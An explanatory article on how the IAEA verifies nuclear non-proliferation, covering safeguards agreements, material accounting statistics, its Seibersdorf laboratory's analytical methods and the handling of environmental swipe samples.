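# How the IAEA Maintains Technical Competence Without Doing Weapons Research

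## What nuclear inspectors need to know and what research the IAEA leaves alone

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It was founded in 1957 and is autonomous within the United Nations system, according to *Treaty Verification* (2025), a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington. CNN reported in December 2025 that the agency had 181 member states and about 2,500 employees. A 35-seat Board of Governors supervises the agency, and a General Conference of all members approves its budget.

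Madden (2026), an evaluator in the IAEA's safeguards department, defines safeguards in *Viewpoint* as technical measures for verifying that no one diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear weapons. In practice, this means bookkeeping, inspection and laboratory analysis.

The IAEA has no weapons laboratory, has never designed a weapon and has little money for research of any kind. It can still do most of its job because inspectors mainly need to know about nuclear material and the plants that make it, such as how much plutonium or uranium a site holds and what a hidden enrichment plant would look like from outside.

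### What states have agreed to

Most safeguards rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the other parties promise not to acquire or make such weapons, or seek help in making them. In Article III, these parties agree to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify that they keep their promise.

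Under these articles, the IAEA's only weapons-related task is to look for diversion towards weapons. The people who know most about bombs come from five governments that have promised under Article I not to help others build them, while the IAEA says its safeguards department draws staff from nearly 100 countries. A weapons secret shared freely in Vienna could soon reach people the treaty is meant to keep it from.

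To carry out Article III, a state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors visit the declared sites to count and measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. By the IAEA's count, 182 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024 had such an agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards.

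After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq that years of routine visits to declared sites under its comprehensive agreement had missed. In response, the Board approved the model text of the additional protocol in 1997. A state with a protocol in force must report much more, including its uranium mines, manufacture of centrifuge parts and fuel-cycle research, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces there for microscopic traces of nuclear material, a technique called environmental sampling.

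By the end of June 2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General's yearly report to the General Conference. If a state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA will conclude at most that its *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol, the IAEA may conclude that *all* its nuclear material did, after an evaluation that can take years. The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion. For 2025 it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 more, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

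### Diversion of declared material

Inspectors' oldest task is to notice when nuclear material that a state has declared goes missing. To judge how much missing material would matter, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope). Both figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they differ from critical masses. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

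At a power reactor, inspectors mostly count, since fuel comes in numbered assemblies. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases are harder to inspect, and there inspectors rely on a material balance, which compares what the plant should hold, by its records, with what they measure. If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 190 kg, it should hold 310 kg. If the measured stock is 309 kg, someone has to decide whether the missing kilogram is measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA routinely evaluates the material balance of every plant of this type whose stock or yearly throughput exceeds one significant quantity.

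Accounting for nuclear material takes chemistry, measurement physics and statistics. An inspector can weigh a can of plutonium oxide and estimate the scale's error without knowing how to build an implosion device. INFCIRC/153, the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, also limits what the IAEA has to prove. Its aim is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". A state is therefore already in trouble if it cannot account for its plutonium, and the IAEA does not have to prove what the missing material is for.

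The IAEA does rely on weapons knowledge, but in the very compressed form of figures. Somebody had to judge that 8 kg of plutonium was about the right quantity, and to estimate how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, since the IAEA bases its detection deadlines on that estimate. In a letter of July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. An inspectorate can take such figures from outside once and use them for decades, but it also inherits any errors in them. The American physicist Thomas Cochran has long argued that the quantities are far too high, because a skilled designer could manage with much less plutonium. The IAEA is poorly placed to settle that argument because it has no weapon designers of its own.

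The Iranian case also shows that technical skill is seldom the only limit on inspectors. After the military attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025, Iran did not let them verify the highly enriched uranium it had earlier declared. IAEA staff know how to measure enriched uranium, but they could not get to it. The agency could therefore draw no conclusion for that year about material at several Iranian facilities, as the European Union noted "with grave concern".

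### Undeclared production

A state may instead make its material in a secret, undeclared plant. Inspectors then cannot draw up a material balance and have to look for signs such as particles of enriched uranium on a wall, an odd import order, or a satellite image of a supposed warehouse with unusually heavy cooling equipment. To interpret these signs, they have to understand the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of industrial steps from uranium ore to reactor fuel and spent fuel. The two most important steps are enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel.

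The IAEA organises this knowledge through acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the routes a state could take to obtain weapons-usable material, whether by diverting declared stock, misusing a declared plant or building a hidden one. They estimate how long each route would take, and the IAEA classifies it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Routes that are short or involve sensitive material or processes get higher detection goals and therefore more inspection. The analysts then set targets for detecting the individual steps and choose the inspections and desk research that could meet them.

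The path ends when the state has the material. The calculation doesn't cover what the state would do next in a weapons workshop, which is the main reason the IAEA can plan its work without weapons research. The questions along the path are about industrial engineering, such as how many centrifuges a small plant would need and whether the state could make them.

Specialists from thirteen states and the European Commission helped the IAEA with the methods for these estimates. They included experts from Russia, the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands, all of which have enrichment plants. To keep the estimates consistent from one state to another, the IAEA defined a model undeclared facility with standard times for processing a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore relies partly on outside knowledge when it decides how closely to watch each country. Involving so many states offers some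 protection, since a government that wanted to skew the estimates would have had to get past a dozen others.

Fuel-cycle knowledge and weapons knowledge overlap more than this division of labour suggests. The same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so an enrichment specialist in Vienna already knows things that would be useful to a state seeking nuclear weapons. The IAEA keeps away only from the design of the weapon itself.

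### Weaponisation

Weaponisation means turning nuclear material into an explosive device. It includes casting and machining metal cores, shaping conventional explosives so that they compress the core evenly, and building a neutron source to start the chain reaction at the right instant. Much of this work involves no nuclear material, so inspectors may have nothing to weigh and no uranium dust to sample.

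Inspectors' usual training is not enough here. Judging whether detonators or calculations are for a bomb or an oil-drilling project takes someone who has worked on bombs, and such people learn their skills in national weapons programmes. The IAEA also has limited legal authority to investigate weapons-related work when nothing links that work to nuclear material, as it acknowledged during its inquiry into Iran in the 2000s. It has conducted few inquiries into weapons-related work and has turned to experts from the nuclear-weapon states for them.

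### What the Statute allows

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, restricts weapons research through the way it defines the agency's powers, without explicitly forbidding it. Under Article II, the agency must ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Article III authorises it to encourage and assist research on atomic energy "for peaceful uses", and to run safeguards. On a generous reading, these powers could include some study of weapons, because it is useful for safeguards. That reading might cover a small group of analysts who know what to look for, but it would be a strained basis for a laboratory that designed warheads, and the weapon states would have good reason to object.

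The same text favours borrowing facilities and equipment over owning them. Article III lets the IAEA acquire its own where those otherwise available to it are inadequate, or come only on terms it considers unsatisfactory. The IAEA itself judges when it needs to do so. Under Article X, members "may" make services, equipment and facilities available, so a member that stops lending breaks no rule.

Article VII of the IAEA Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff "to a minimum", which encourages it to look outside for specialists it needs only occasionally. Staff must also neither seek nor receive instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. Technical competence is among the paramount considerations in hiring, with due regard to wide geographical recruitment. So the drafters wanted a small, expert and independent secretariat, but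 they did not specify how it would stay independent of the states whose expertise it would have to use.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists wrote for the US government in 1946, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The authority would also do its own research, including on atomic explosives, so that it would always know at least as much as anyone it had to police. The plan that grew out of the report failed in the early Cold War, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, received no such mandate.

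### The scale of the work

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, in 191 states, and collected nearly 1,000 samples. It maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports these figures from a video at the agency's November 2026 safeguards symposium. For 2024, the IAEA counted more than 1,300 sites, including small holdings outside nuclear plants.

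The IAEA's safeguards department employs around 870 people, including about 275 inspectors who are regularly sent into the field, or roughly one for every five sites. According to the IAEA, the material they monitor came to 235,939 significant quantities in 2023, most of it in forms that would need considerable processing before they could be used in a bomb. One ten-thousandth of that stock is about 24 significant quantities, which is why small measurement errors get so much attention.

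The IAEA funds this work from its regular budget and from extrabudgetary contributions. The regular budget is its core income and comes from dues assessed on every member state. Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary, given in cash or in kind, and often for a purpose the donor names. The regular budget pays for inspections, while new methods and instruments depend heavily on voluntary support, according to the department's document for potential donors, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026). Much of that help comes through support programmes, which are standing arrangements by which 23 states and the European Commission supply equipment, research, experts or training sites.

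Groups made up of the safeguards department's own staff evaluate each country and make the final judgement about it, but much of what they work with comes from elsewhere.

| Need | What the IAEA owns | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Sample analysis | Its Safeguards Analytical Laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna | National laboratories in a qualified network |
| Instruments | Cameras, seals and measuring devices, with workshops to maintain them | Much of the development and testing; some equipment for joint use with national authorities |
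| People | Inspectors, analysts and evaluators | Cost-free experts, who work in the secretariat while a member state bears the cost |
| Training | Its own courses and instructors | Nuclear plants in member states where inspectors can practise |
| Knowledge of weapons | No design or testing programme | Specialists from nuclear-weapon states, case by case |
| Money | The regular budget | Extrabudgetary contributions |

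## Measuring nuclear material in the IAEA's own laboratory

The IAEA's Nuclear Material Laboratory in Seibersdorf, about 35 km south-east of Vienna, analyses uranium and plutonium that inspectors have collected at plants. The Environmental Sample Laboratory next to it analyses swipes. The Nuclear Material Laboratory mainly uses destructive analysis, in which chemists use up a small sample to measure exactly how much uranium or plutonium it contains and in which isotopes.

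Inspectors carry portable detectors, but they need a laboratory to catch someone who removes small amounts of nuclear material over time. *Revealing facts through science for nuclear verification* (Jawerth, 2016) calls this a bias defect and distinguishes it from a gross defect, in which whole items are missing, and a partial defect, in which someone has removed a large share of an item. A handheld gamma detector pointed at a cylinder of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, measures the enrichment to within about 7%. That is precise enough to expose natural uranium passed off as enriched, but not to reveal a plant that misstates its uranium by half a percent year after year.

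### Taking and shipping a sample

Suppose a fuel plant holds a few hundred drums of uranium oxide powder. The inspectors pick some drums at random and weigh them. The operator's staff then take a few grams from each while an inspector watches, and weigh these samples. Chemists at Seibersdorf weigh the samples again, which helps them notice if powder has spilled or absorbed moisture on the way.

A sample has to be representative of the drum it comes from, and later chemistry can't correct for an unrepresentative one. Sampling adds an error of about 0.2% for clean oxide powder, about 0.05% for solid fuel pellets, and around 10% for dirty scrap. Even an excellent analysis of a scrap sample is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the scrap.

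Dissolved spent fuel is harder to transport because it is intensely radioactive. *The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory*, a 1977 article in the IAEA Bulletin, describes a procedure in which plant staff dilute the solution 200 to 500 times while inspectors watch. A vial of one to three millilitres, containing about a milligram of uranium and 10 to 20 micrograms of plutonium, then goes to Austria.

Every container carries an anonymous barcode and comes with a list of the analyses the inspectors want. According to an IAEA fact sheet (2012), the chemists do not know which country the sample came from. This protects the state's confidential data and makes it harder for a chemist to favour or harm a government. The protection is probably weaker for some materials, such as spent fuel. Few countries under full safeguards reprocess it, so a chemist who receives a vial of it could make a good guess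 at its origin.

### Dissolving it and counting isotopes

The simplest method for pure uranium oxide is to heat a few grams to 900°C, which turns the powder into an oxide of known composition, and weigh the result. Impurities add to the weight, so the chemists must measure them separately.

Titration is more selective. The chemist dissolves the sample, converts all the uranium to one chemical state, and adds a reagent of known strength until all the uranium has reacted. The chemist then calculates the amount of uranium from the amount of reagent used. For plutonium, chemists can instead measure the electric charge needed to change its chemical state, but they must correct for iron in the sample, which distorts the result.

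These methods need milligrams of material, far more plutonium than a diluted spent-fuel vial contains. For such samples the laboratory uses isotope dilution mass spectrometry. The chemist adds a precisely known amount of an isotope that is rare in the sample, called a spike, and measures the ratio of isotopes in the mixture. If the sample has no plutonium-242 of its own, the calculation is

plutonium-239 atoms in the sample = measured ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-242 × plutonium-242 atoms added.

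If the spike is 10 micrograms of plutonium-242 and the instrument measures 1.5 atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-242, the sample held about 14.8 micrograms of plutonium-239. The figure is slightly under 15 because an atom of plutonium-239 weighs a little less than one of plutonium-242. Plutonium from high-burnup fuel, which has spent a long time in a reactor, already contains some plutonium-242, typically eight atoms for every hundred of plutonium-239, so the chemists also measure an unspiked portion and correct for the plutonium-242 that was already in the sample.

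With this method, losses after mixing don't affect the result. If half the mixture spills, the ratio in the other half is the same. Inspectors can therefore have the spike added at the plant, and the chemists in Seibersdorf can purify the sample without recovering all the material. They put a purified drop on a metal filament and heat it until it gives off charged atoms. A magnet bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply than those of the heavier ones, and a detector measures each isotope separately.

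### Comparing the result with the operator's figure

IAEA specialists use the drum's weight and the percentage of uranium in the sample to calculate how much uranium the drum holds. They compare this with the declared amount and with past results from the same part of the plant. The calculated and declared amounts almost never agree exactly, so the specialists need to know how much disagreement is normal.

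The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) provides the standard for judging measurement quality. For each method and material, its tables list the error that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve under normal working conditions. The errors are given as standard deviations, which measure how widely repeated measurements scatter. The target is 0.14% for titration of pure uranium. For plutonium by isotope dilution, it ranges from 0.18% to 0.42%, depending on the working conditions and the quality of the spike.

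Each target has one component for random error and one for systematic error. Random error differs from one measurement to the next and shrinks when analysts average many results. Systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated scale, shifts a whole series of results the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it.

For instance, an operator might declare that its powder is 88.0% uranium while Seibersdorf measures 87.7%, a relative difference of 0.34%. If both sides took their own samples and used titration, the target values imply a standard deviation of about 0.35% for the difference between their results, so this gap is unremarkable for one drum. If the gap still averages 0.34% over 50 drums, it is more than twice the expected standard deviation of 0.15%, and someone should look for a cause. Testing 5,000 drums would barely reduce that standard deviation, because nearly all the remaining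 uncertainty is systematic.

A working group of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association drew up the first such targets in 1979, and the IAEA has issued its own since 1993. Its analysts start from a database of more than thirty years of paired measurements, made by an operator and an inspector on the same material. Specialists from outside the IAEA then review the estimates, and they led nine of the twelve expert groups for the latest revision. Four of those leaders came from American national laboratories, and one came from the Brazilian navy's technology centre, which develops enrichment centrifuges.

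Plant operators also take part, so some of the people whose measurements the IAEA will judge help set the targets. The database guards well against lax targets, because an operator who argues for a generous figure has to explain why the records show better performance. It offers less protection for new methods, because where the IAEA has too few paired results, it publishes provisional values based on the specialists' own tests and judgement. The targets are not binding, but safeguards agreements require a state's measurement system to match the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality.

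### The material balance of a large plant

Small errors matter most at a large reprocessing plant. In a simplified example, a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and inspectors close one material balance at the end of the year. The combined measurement error is a fixed percentage of the throughput and follows a normal distribution.

With an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation (sigma) of the balance is 80 kg. Even if nobody has taken anything, the balance will often differ from zero by tens of kilograms, so the evaluators need a threshold for raising an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years, the threshold is about 1.65 sigma, or 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would cross it only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65 sigma above the threshold,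 or about 3.3 sigma in total. This is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

| Uncertainty of the whole balance | Sigma | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| 0.3% | 24 kg | 79 kg | about 10 |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 |

The first row uses the international standard for plutonium at reprocessing plants, which the IAEA set in the 1970s. The IAEA acknowledges that its standards for whole material balances reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago and that nobody has revised them. The second row is close to the best that current target values allow. Under those values, measuring the plutonium concentration and liquid volume at the plant's entrance introduces a combined systematic error of a little over 0.2%, and measuring the product adds more. The third row would require the whole plant's material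 balance to be as accurate as a single reading on a good electronic balance.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Thomas Cochran (2005) put the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. He argued from figures like these that, without an informer, the IAEA could miss the diversion of a significant quantity from a large plant over about a month. If anything, this understates the limits of accounting alone, since the 1% row works out at 22 kg a month. How far his claim applies to a real plant depends on what inspectors do besides accounting.

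### What better chemistry cannot fix

A better laboratory reduces the errors in concentration and isotopic composition, but the amount of plutonium in a tank is its concentration times the volume of liquid. Plants determine the volume by bubbling air through tubes in the liquid and measuring the pressure. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a problem with this method at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan. The designers had put sheaths around the tubes in the main input tank to steady them. During testing, air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. The plutonium figure for the tank would therefore have been wrong even with a flawless analysis in Seibersdorf, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

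At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis. The filter removed particles of undissolved fuel, so nobody measured the plutonium in them. Some of that plutonium went into the waste and contributed to the discrepancy in the plant's accounts. Plutonium also stays behind in pipes, pumps and the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel. Chemical analysis does not protect against an operator who swaps a sample or removes material before the first measuring point.

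Closing the balance more often helps inspectors detect losses sooner. In the simplified example, a monthly balance at 1% uncertainty has a sigma of about 6.7 kg. Inspectors would probably notice a sudden loss of 22 kg within weeks, whereas it might never stand out in the yearly figure. A systematic error that repeats every month could still mask a slow loss. The IAEA introduced monthly balances at Tokai, an older Japanese reprocessing plant, in 1991. It found that the operator's error estimates were unreliable and that the results needed regular interpretation.

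For the rest, inspectors monitor how the plant operates. At Rokkasho, the IAEA judged that slightly fewer than 100 of the hundreds of tanks mattered for safeguards. It helped calibrate those tanks and tracks the movement of the liquid. The operator could not remove plutonium solution without a transfer that showed in the levels of several tanks. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings from the operator's own paper charts for 25 tanks, but falsifying many of the charts consistently would have taken great effort. Cameras and seals cover the stores, and inspectors checked the pipework during construction, partly with a laser scanner that the European Commission's research centre developed at the IAEA's request.

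These measures make diversion harder and riskier, since a thief would have to evade the cameras and falsify the tank records as well as deceive the accountants. The added protection is hard to quantify, because a year of uneventful camera footage can't be converted into kilograms of material. The IAEA's confidence in a large plant therefore depends partly on expert judgement, and its inspectors need to understand process engineering as well as chemistry.

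### Building the laboratory, and rebuilding it

The IAEA opened its first laboratory in 1959 in the basement of its headquarters, which was then in a former grand hotel in Vienna. In 1962 the IAEA moved its laboratories to Seibersdorf, next to Austria's nuclear research centre. A dedicated safeguards laboratory began work there in 1976, with staff and equipment for up to 2,000 samples a year.

Many of the methods used in the IAEA's laboratory came from national programmes. Two British chemists developed the main uranium titration at Winfrith, a nuclear research site in England, and the New Brunswick Laboratory in the United States refined it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also American, custom-built one of the IAEA laboratory's two mass spectrometers. It could work with about a hundredth as much material as the other, more conventional one. Oak Ridge scientists also proposed soaking tiny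 resin beads in spent-fuel solution at the plant. The beads take up uranium and plutonium but leave behind most of the highly radioactive waste, which makes the samples much easier to ship.

In 2007 the IAEA's director warned that the laboratory building was outmoded and no longer met UN safety standards, and asked member states for €27.2 million, as Dawn's *Plutonium leak at IAEA lab contained* reported the following year. One night in August 2008, pressure burst a small sealed sample bottle in a safe, contaminating the storage area with plutonium but hurting no one. Austrian experts later tested soil, plants and water outside and found no release, according to UN News' *Tests confirm no radioactivity release from incident at UN laboratory*.

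In 2009 the IAEA started the Enhancing Capabilities of the Safeguards Analytical Services (ECAS) project, which became the largest capital investment in the agency's history. The project completed an extension for environmental samples in 2011 and the shell of the new Nuclear Material Laboratory in 2013. *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) reports that staff took two years to move in and did so without interrupting the analyses. The laboratory received its full operating authorisation in December 2015.

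The project eventually cost €77.16 million, of which 18 member states gave €56.08 million, or 73%, in voluntary contributions. The IAEA described it as on time and on budget, which is true of the plan as later approved. At the ground-breaking ceremony, the Director General had set a target of €65.9 million for the minimum requirements, with a third of the money still to be raised and completion due in 2014. When the building was complete in 2013, much of the infrastructure for running it safely, including security, had still not been built or paid for. The IAEA spent years raising money for a laboratory it could hardly do without, though donors eventually provided what was needed.

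The modernisation increased the laboratory's capacity for nuclear material samples by more than half. It cut the time for a plutonium analysis from 55 days to 35, and for a uranium analysis from 20 days to 15. The speed probably mattered more than the capacity, because in 2016 the laboratory was handling over 600 nuclear material samples a year, far below the 2,000 that planners in the 1970s had allowed for. This was partly because portable instruments had taken over some of the work.

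The one-month deadline for highly enriched uranium also applies to separated plutonium, except in some states with the broader conclusion. Even at 35 days, a plutonium sample sent to Seibersdorf would miss that deadline before anyone had evaluated the result.

### Choosing where to measure

The IAEA therefore uses a laboratory at the Rokkasho plant. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA studied how to safeguard such a large plant, mostly at Japan's expense. They recommended an on-site laboratory to save shipping costs and deliver results in time. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA and Japan have run one jointly since 2005. The Japanese partner is the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a technical support organisation for safeguards. NMCC and the IAEA analyse the samples independently and draw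 their own conclusions.

In 2012, before the plant was fully operational, the laboratory analysed about 80 samples a year. The IAEA expected it to handle 350 a year once the plant was running at full scale. One large reprocessing plant would then produce more than half as many samples as Seibersdorf receives from the whole world.

Faster methods are somewhat less accurate. Laboratories at reprocessing plants often use a densitometer, which sends X-rays through the solution and measures its uranium and plutonium content from the X-rays the solution absorbs or gives off. The method needs little preparation, but its target uncertainty for plutonium in dissolved spent fuel is 0.94%, at least twice that of isotope dilution. Inspectors can use the quick result to spot a large problem and a slower mass spectrometer measurement to look for a small one.

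The on-site laboratory also has no good substitute. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023) explain in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* that if it broke down while the plant was running, there would be too many samples, requiring too much preparation, to send elsewhere. Their company, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, operates the plant and has agreed to cooperate with the IAEA and the Japanese government so that safeguards analysis could continue in the company's own laboratory. In an emergency, inspectors would therefore check the operator's figures in the operator's laboratory, where Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that authenticating samples and procedures is a challenge. Inspectors could bring their own standards and watch every step, but they would have less control than in the on-site laboratory.

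For uranium, a third choice is to take the equipment to the plant only when inspectors need it. The European Commission's research centre developed a transportable system for this called COMPUCEA (Combined Procedure for Uranium Concentration and Enrichment Assay). Berlizov and Bonner (2017) report in *In-Situ Analytical Methods for Early Bias Defect Verification Results* that the IAEA has used it routinely since 2011 at fuel fabrication and conversion plants.

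The analysts dissolve about five grams of material in nitric acid and dilute it to a standard concentration. They shine X-rays through one portion. Uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly just above a certain energy than just below it, and the size of that jump shows how much uranium is in the solution. Gamma detectors measure the radiation from uranium-235 in another portion, which gives the enrichment. The three X-ray runs take about 50 minutes in total and the three gamma runs about 100. For uranium content in pellets, the X-ray measurement has a target uncertainty of 0.22%, compared with 0.14% for titration, but it can still detect a bias defect. Inspectors also get the result while they are still at the plant and can ask questions about it.

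| | Seibersdorf | Rokkasho joint laboratory | COMPUCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Uranium and plutonium from many plants | Samples from the Rokkasho plant | Uranium |
| Delay | About 15 days for uranium and 35 for plutonium after the modernisation | Short, with no shipping abroad | Results on site |
| Control | The IAEA's own building and staff | Shared with Japan, on the operator's site | The IAEA's or the European Commission's analysts, in a plant |
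| Main weakness | Transport | No comparable substitute if it fails | No plutonium; chemistry under field conditions |

COMPUCEA is most useful where shipping is difficult. Uranium hexafluoride is hard to ship because it is corrosive and gives off toxic fumes in moist air. With help from the European Commission, the IAEA adapted the system for this material and now uses it on samples from enrichment plants. The IAEA says this helps it detect undeclared production of highly enriched uranium in time. The Brazilian–Argentine nuclear inspectorate developed an alternative, the Cristallini method. An inspector lets the hexafluoride react with small pellets of aluminium oxide, which hold the uranium in a solid form that is safer to ship. The IAEA was still testing the method in three states in 2025. The method's provisional target value is based on only 16 pairs of samples.

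### Research and reference materials

The laboratory's own research is mostly practical. Its scientists take methods that others have invented, measure their errors, and adapt them for inspectors. For example, they have tested whether a portable gamma detector can measure low concentrations of uranium, such as those in scrap and waste, without a sample leaving the plant. They also calibrate equipment for field use and train inspectors to take representative samples.

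A small staff can do this work well, and doing it gives the IAEA enough expertise to notice when a method developed elsewhere performs worse than its inventors promised. But the densitometer and COMPUCEA came from the European Commission's institute in Karlsruhe, the titration from Britain, and the resin beads from Oak Ridge. If those institutions lost interest in safeguards, the IAEA could keep using its current methods for years but would have trouble replacing them.

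A shortage of reference materials would affect the laboratory sooner. These are samples whose composition a specialised laboratory has measured and certified. Chemists use them to calibrate their instruments and check their results. COMPUCEA, for instance, needs certified uranium pellets for calibration in the field, and the work on uranium hexafluoride depended on standards certified by the European Commission's research centre. Support programmes supply the IAEA with some of these materials.

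An error in a reference material systematically shifts every result that depends on that material. It can also go unnoticed. If an operator and the IAEA calibrate with the same faulty standard, their figures may both be wrong even though they agree. Using standards from several producers and comparing results between laboratories reduces this risk, provided that there are enough producers.

Some reference materials are so rare and valuable that the IAEA had already stored them for more than 20 years when it moved them to its new building. In December 2017, a glass ampoule of neptunium-237 solution burst in a staff member's hands during a routine check and contaminated the room. Amaraggi, Kohl and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Contamination Incident At The IAEA Safeguards Analytical Laboratory* that radiation had probably split the water in the solution and that the resulting gas had built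 up until the glass broke. Pressure in a small sealed container had also caused the 2008 leak in the old building.

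## Sending swipe samples to national laboratories and checking the results

Environmental sampling can sometimes expose an undeclared plant, which analysing declared uranium and plutonium can't do. Even a well-sealed process lets some dust escape, and inspectors can collect it on cotton cloths called swipes. Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the IAEA's samples of declared material but sends most of the swipes to laboratories in member states, so the IAEA depends on some governments for evidence it may have to use against others.

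Inspectors improvised swipe sampling in Iraq in the 1990s, after bombing wrecked a nuclear site and left nothing to sample in the usual way. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, they wiped items from the ruins with cotton towels. Analysts found uranium of every grade on the towels, from highly enriched to depleted, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA made environmental sampling a regular safeguards measure in 1996.

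### From the inspected site to the laboratory

Technicians pack the sampling kits in a clean room at the Environmental Sample Laboratory, where filtered air and air showers keep out dust. Each kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton cloths about 10 cm square, and bags. Inspectors open the kit only at the place they want to sample. They wipe several surfaces, seal the cloths in small bags, and put those bags in an outer bag.

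The precautions are necessary because the instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. If an inspector visited an enrichment plant the week before, a grain of dust on their sleeve could look like evidence of secret enrichment.

All swipes go to Seibersdorf first. Staff there screen them for gamma rays, as *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples* describes, and identify the main elements on them. Swipes from hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material, can carry far more radioactivity than those from an enrichment plant and need different handling. Staff then replace the labels with codes that hide the country and the site, and send the swipes out.

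As with spent fuel, the codes don't always hide where a sample came from. A laboratory that found uranium enriched to 60% in 2022 could easily have guessed that it came from Iran, the only state without nuclear weapons known to be making it.

The laboratories send their results to Vienna, where evaluators compare them with the state's declarations and with earlier results from the same site. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a work plan for donors, lists this evaluation separately from the laboratory work and assigns it to the staff who manage safeguards information. The evaluators therefore don't measure the swipes themselves, and the laboratory staff who do are not supposed to know where the samples came from.

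### Bulk analysis and particle analysis

Laboratories examine swipes in two ways. In bulk analysis, chemists burn the whole cloth to ash, dissolve the ash and measure how much of each uranium and plutonium isotope it contains, according to the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025). In particle analysis, they remove particles from the cloth and measure them one by one. The IAEA typically sends samples out for both analyses at the same time.

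Bulk analysis measures everything on the cloth but gives only an average. *Determination of picogram amounts of uranium in micrometre-sized particles by isotope dilution* (Venchiarutti, Stadelmann and colleagues, 2021) puts the natural uranium on a typical swipe at two to three nanograms (billionths of a gram). Suppose a swipe with 2.5 nanograms of natural uranium also picks up one particle of 90% enriched uranium, a thousandth of a millimetre across. That particle contains about 4 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium. Bulk analysis would put the enrichment of the whole swipe at about 0.85%, compared with 0.71% for natural uranium. An evaluator might well attribute that to traces of ordinary reactor fuel. Particle analysis could find the weapons-grade particle, if the analysts picked it out from the other dust.

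The older way to find uranium particles in a swipe sample is fission-track mass spectrometry. Analysts place the particles against a plastic film and put them in a research reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic. A chemical bath makes the tracks visible. Analysts then locate the particle at the centre of each cluster of tracks, move it to a metal filament and measure its isotopes in a mass spectrometer. Highly enriched particles stand out because they leave the most tracks, but depleted ones are easy to miss. The method needs access to a reactor and can take weeks or months.

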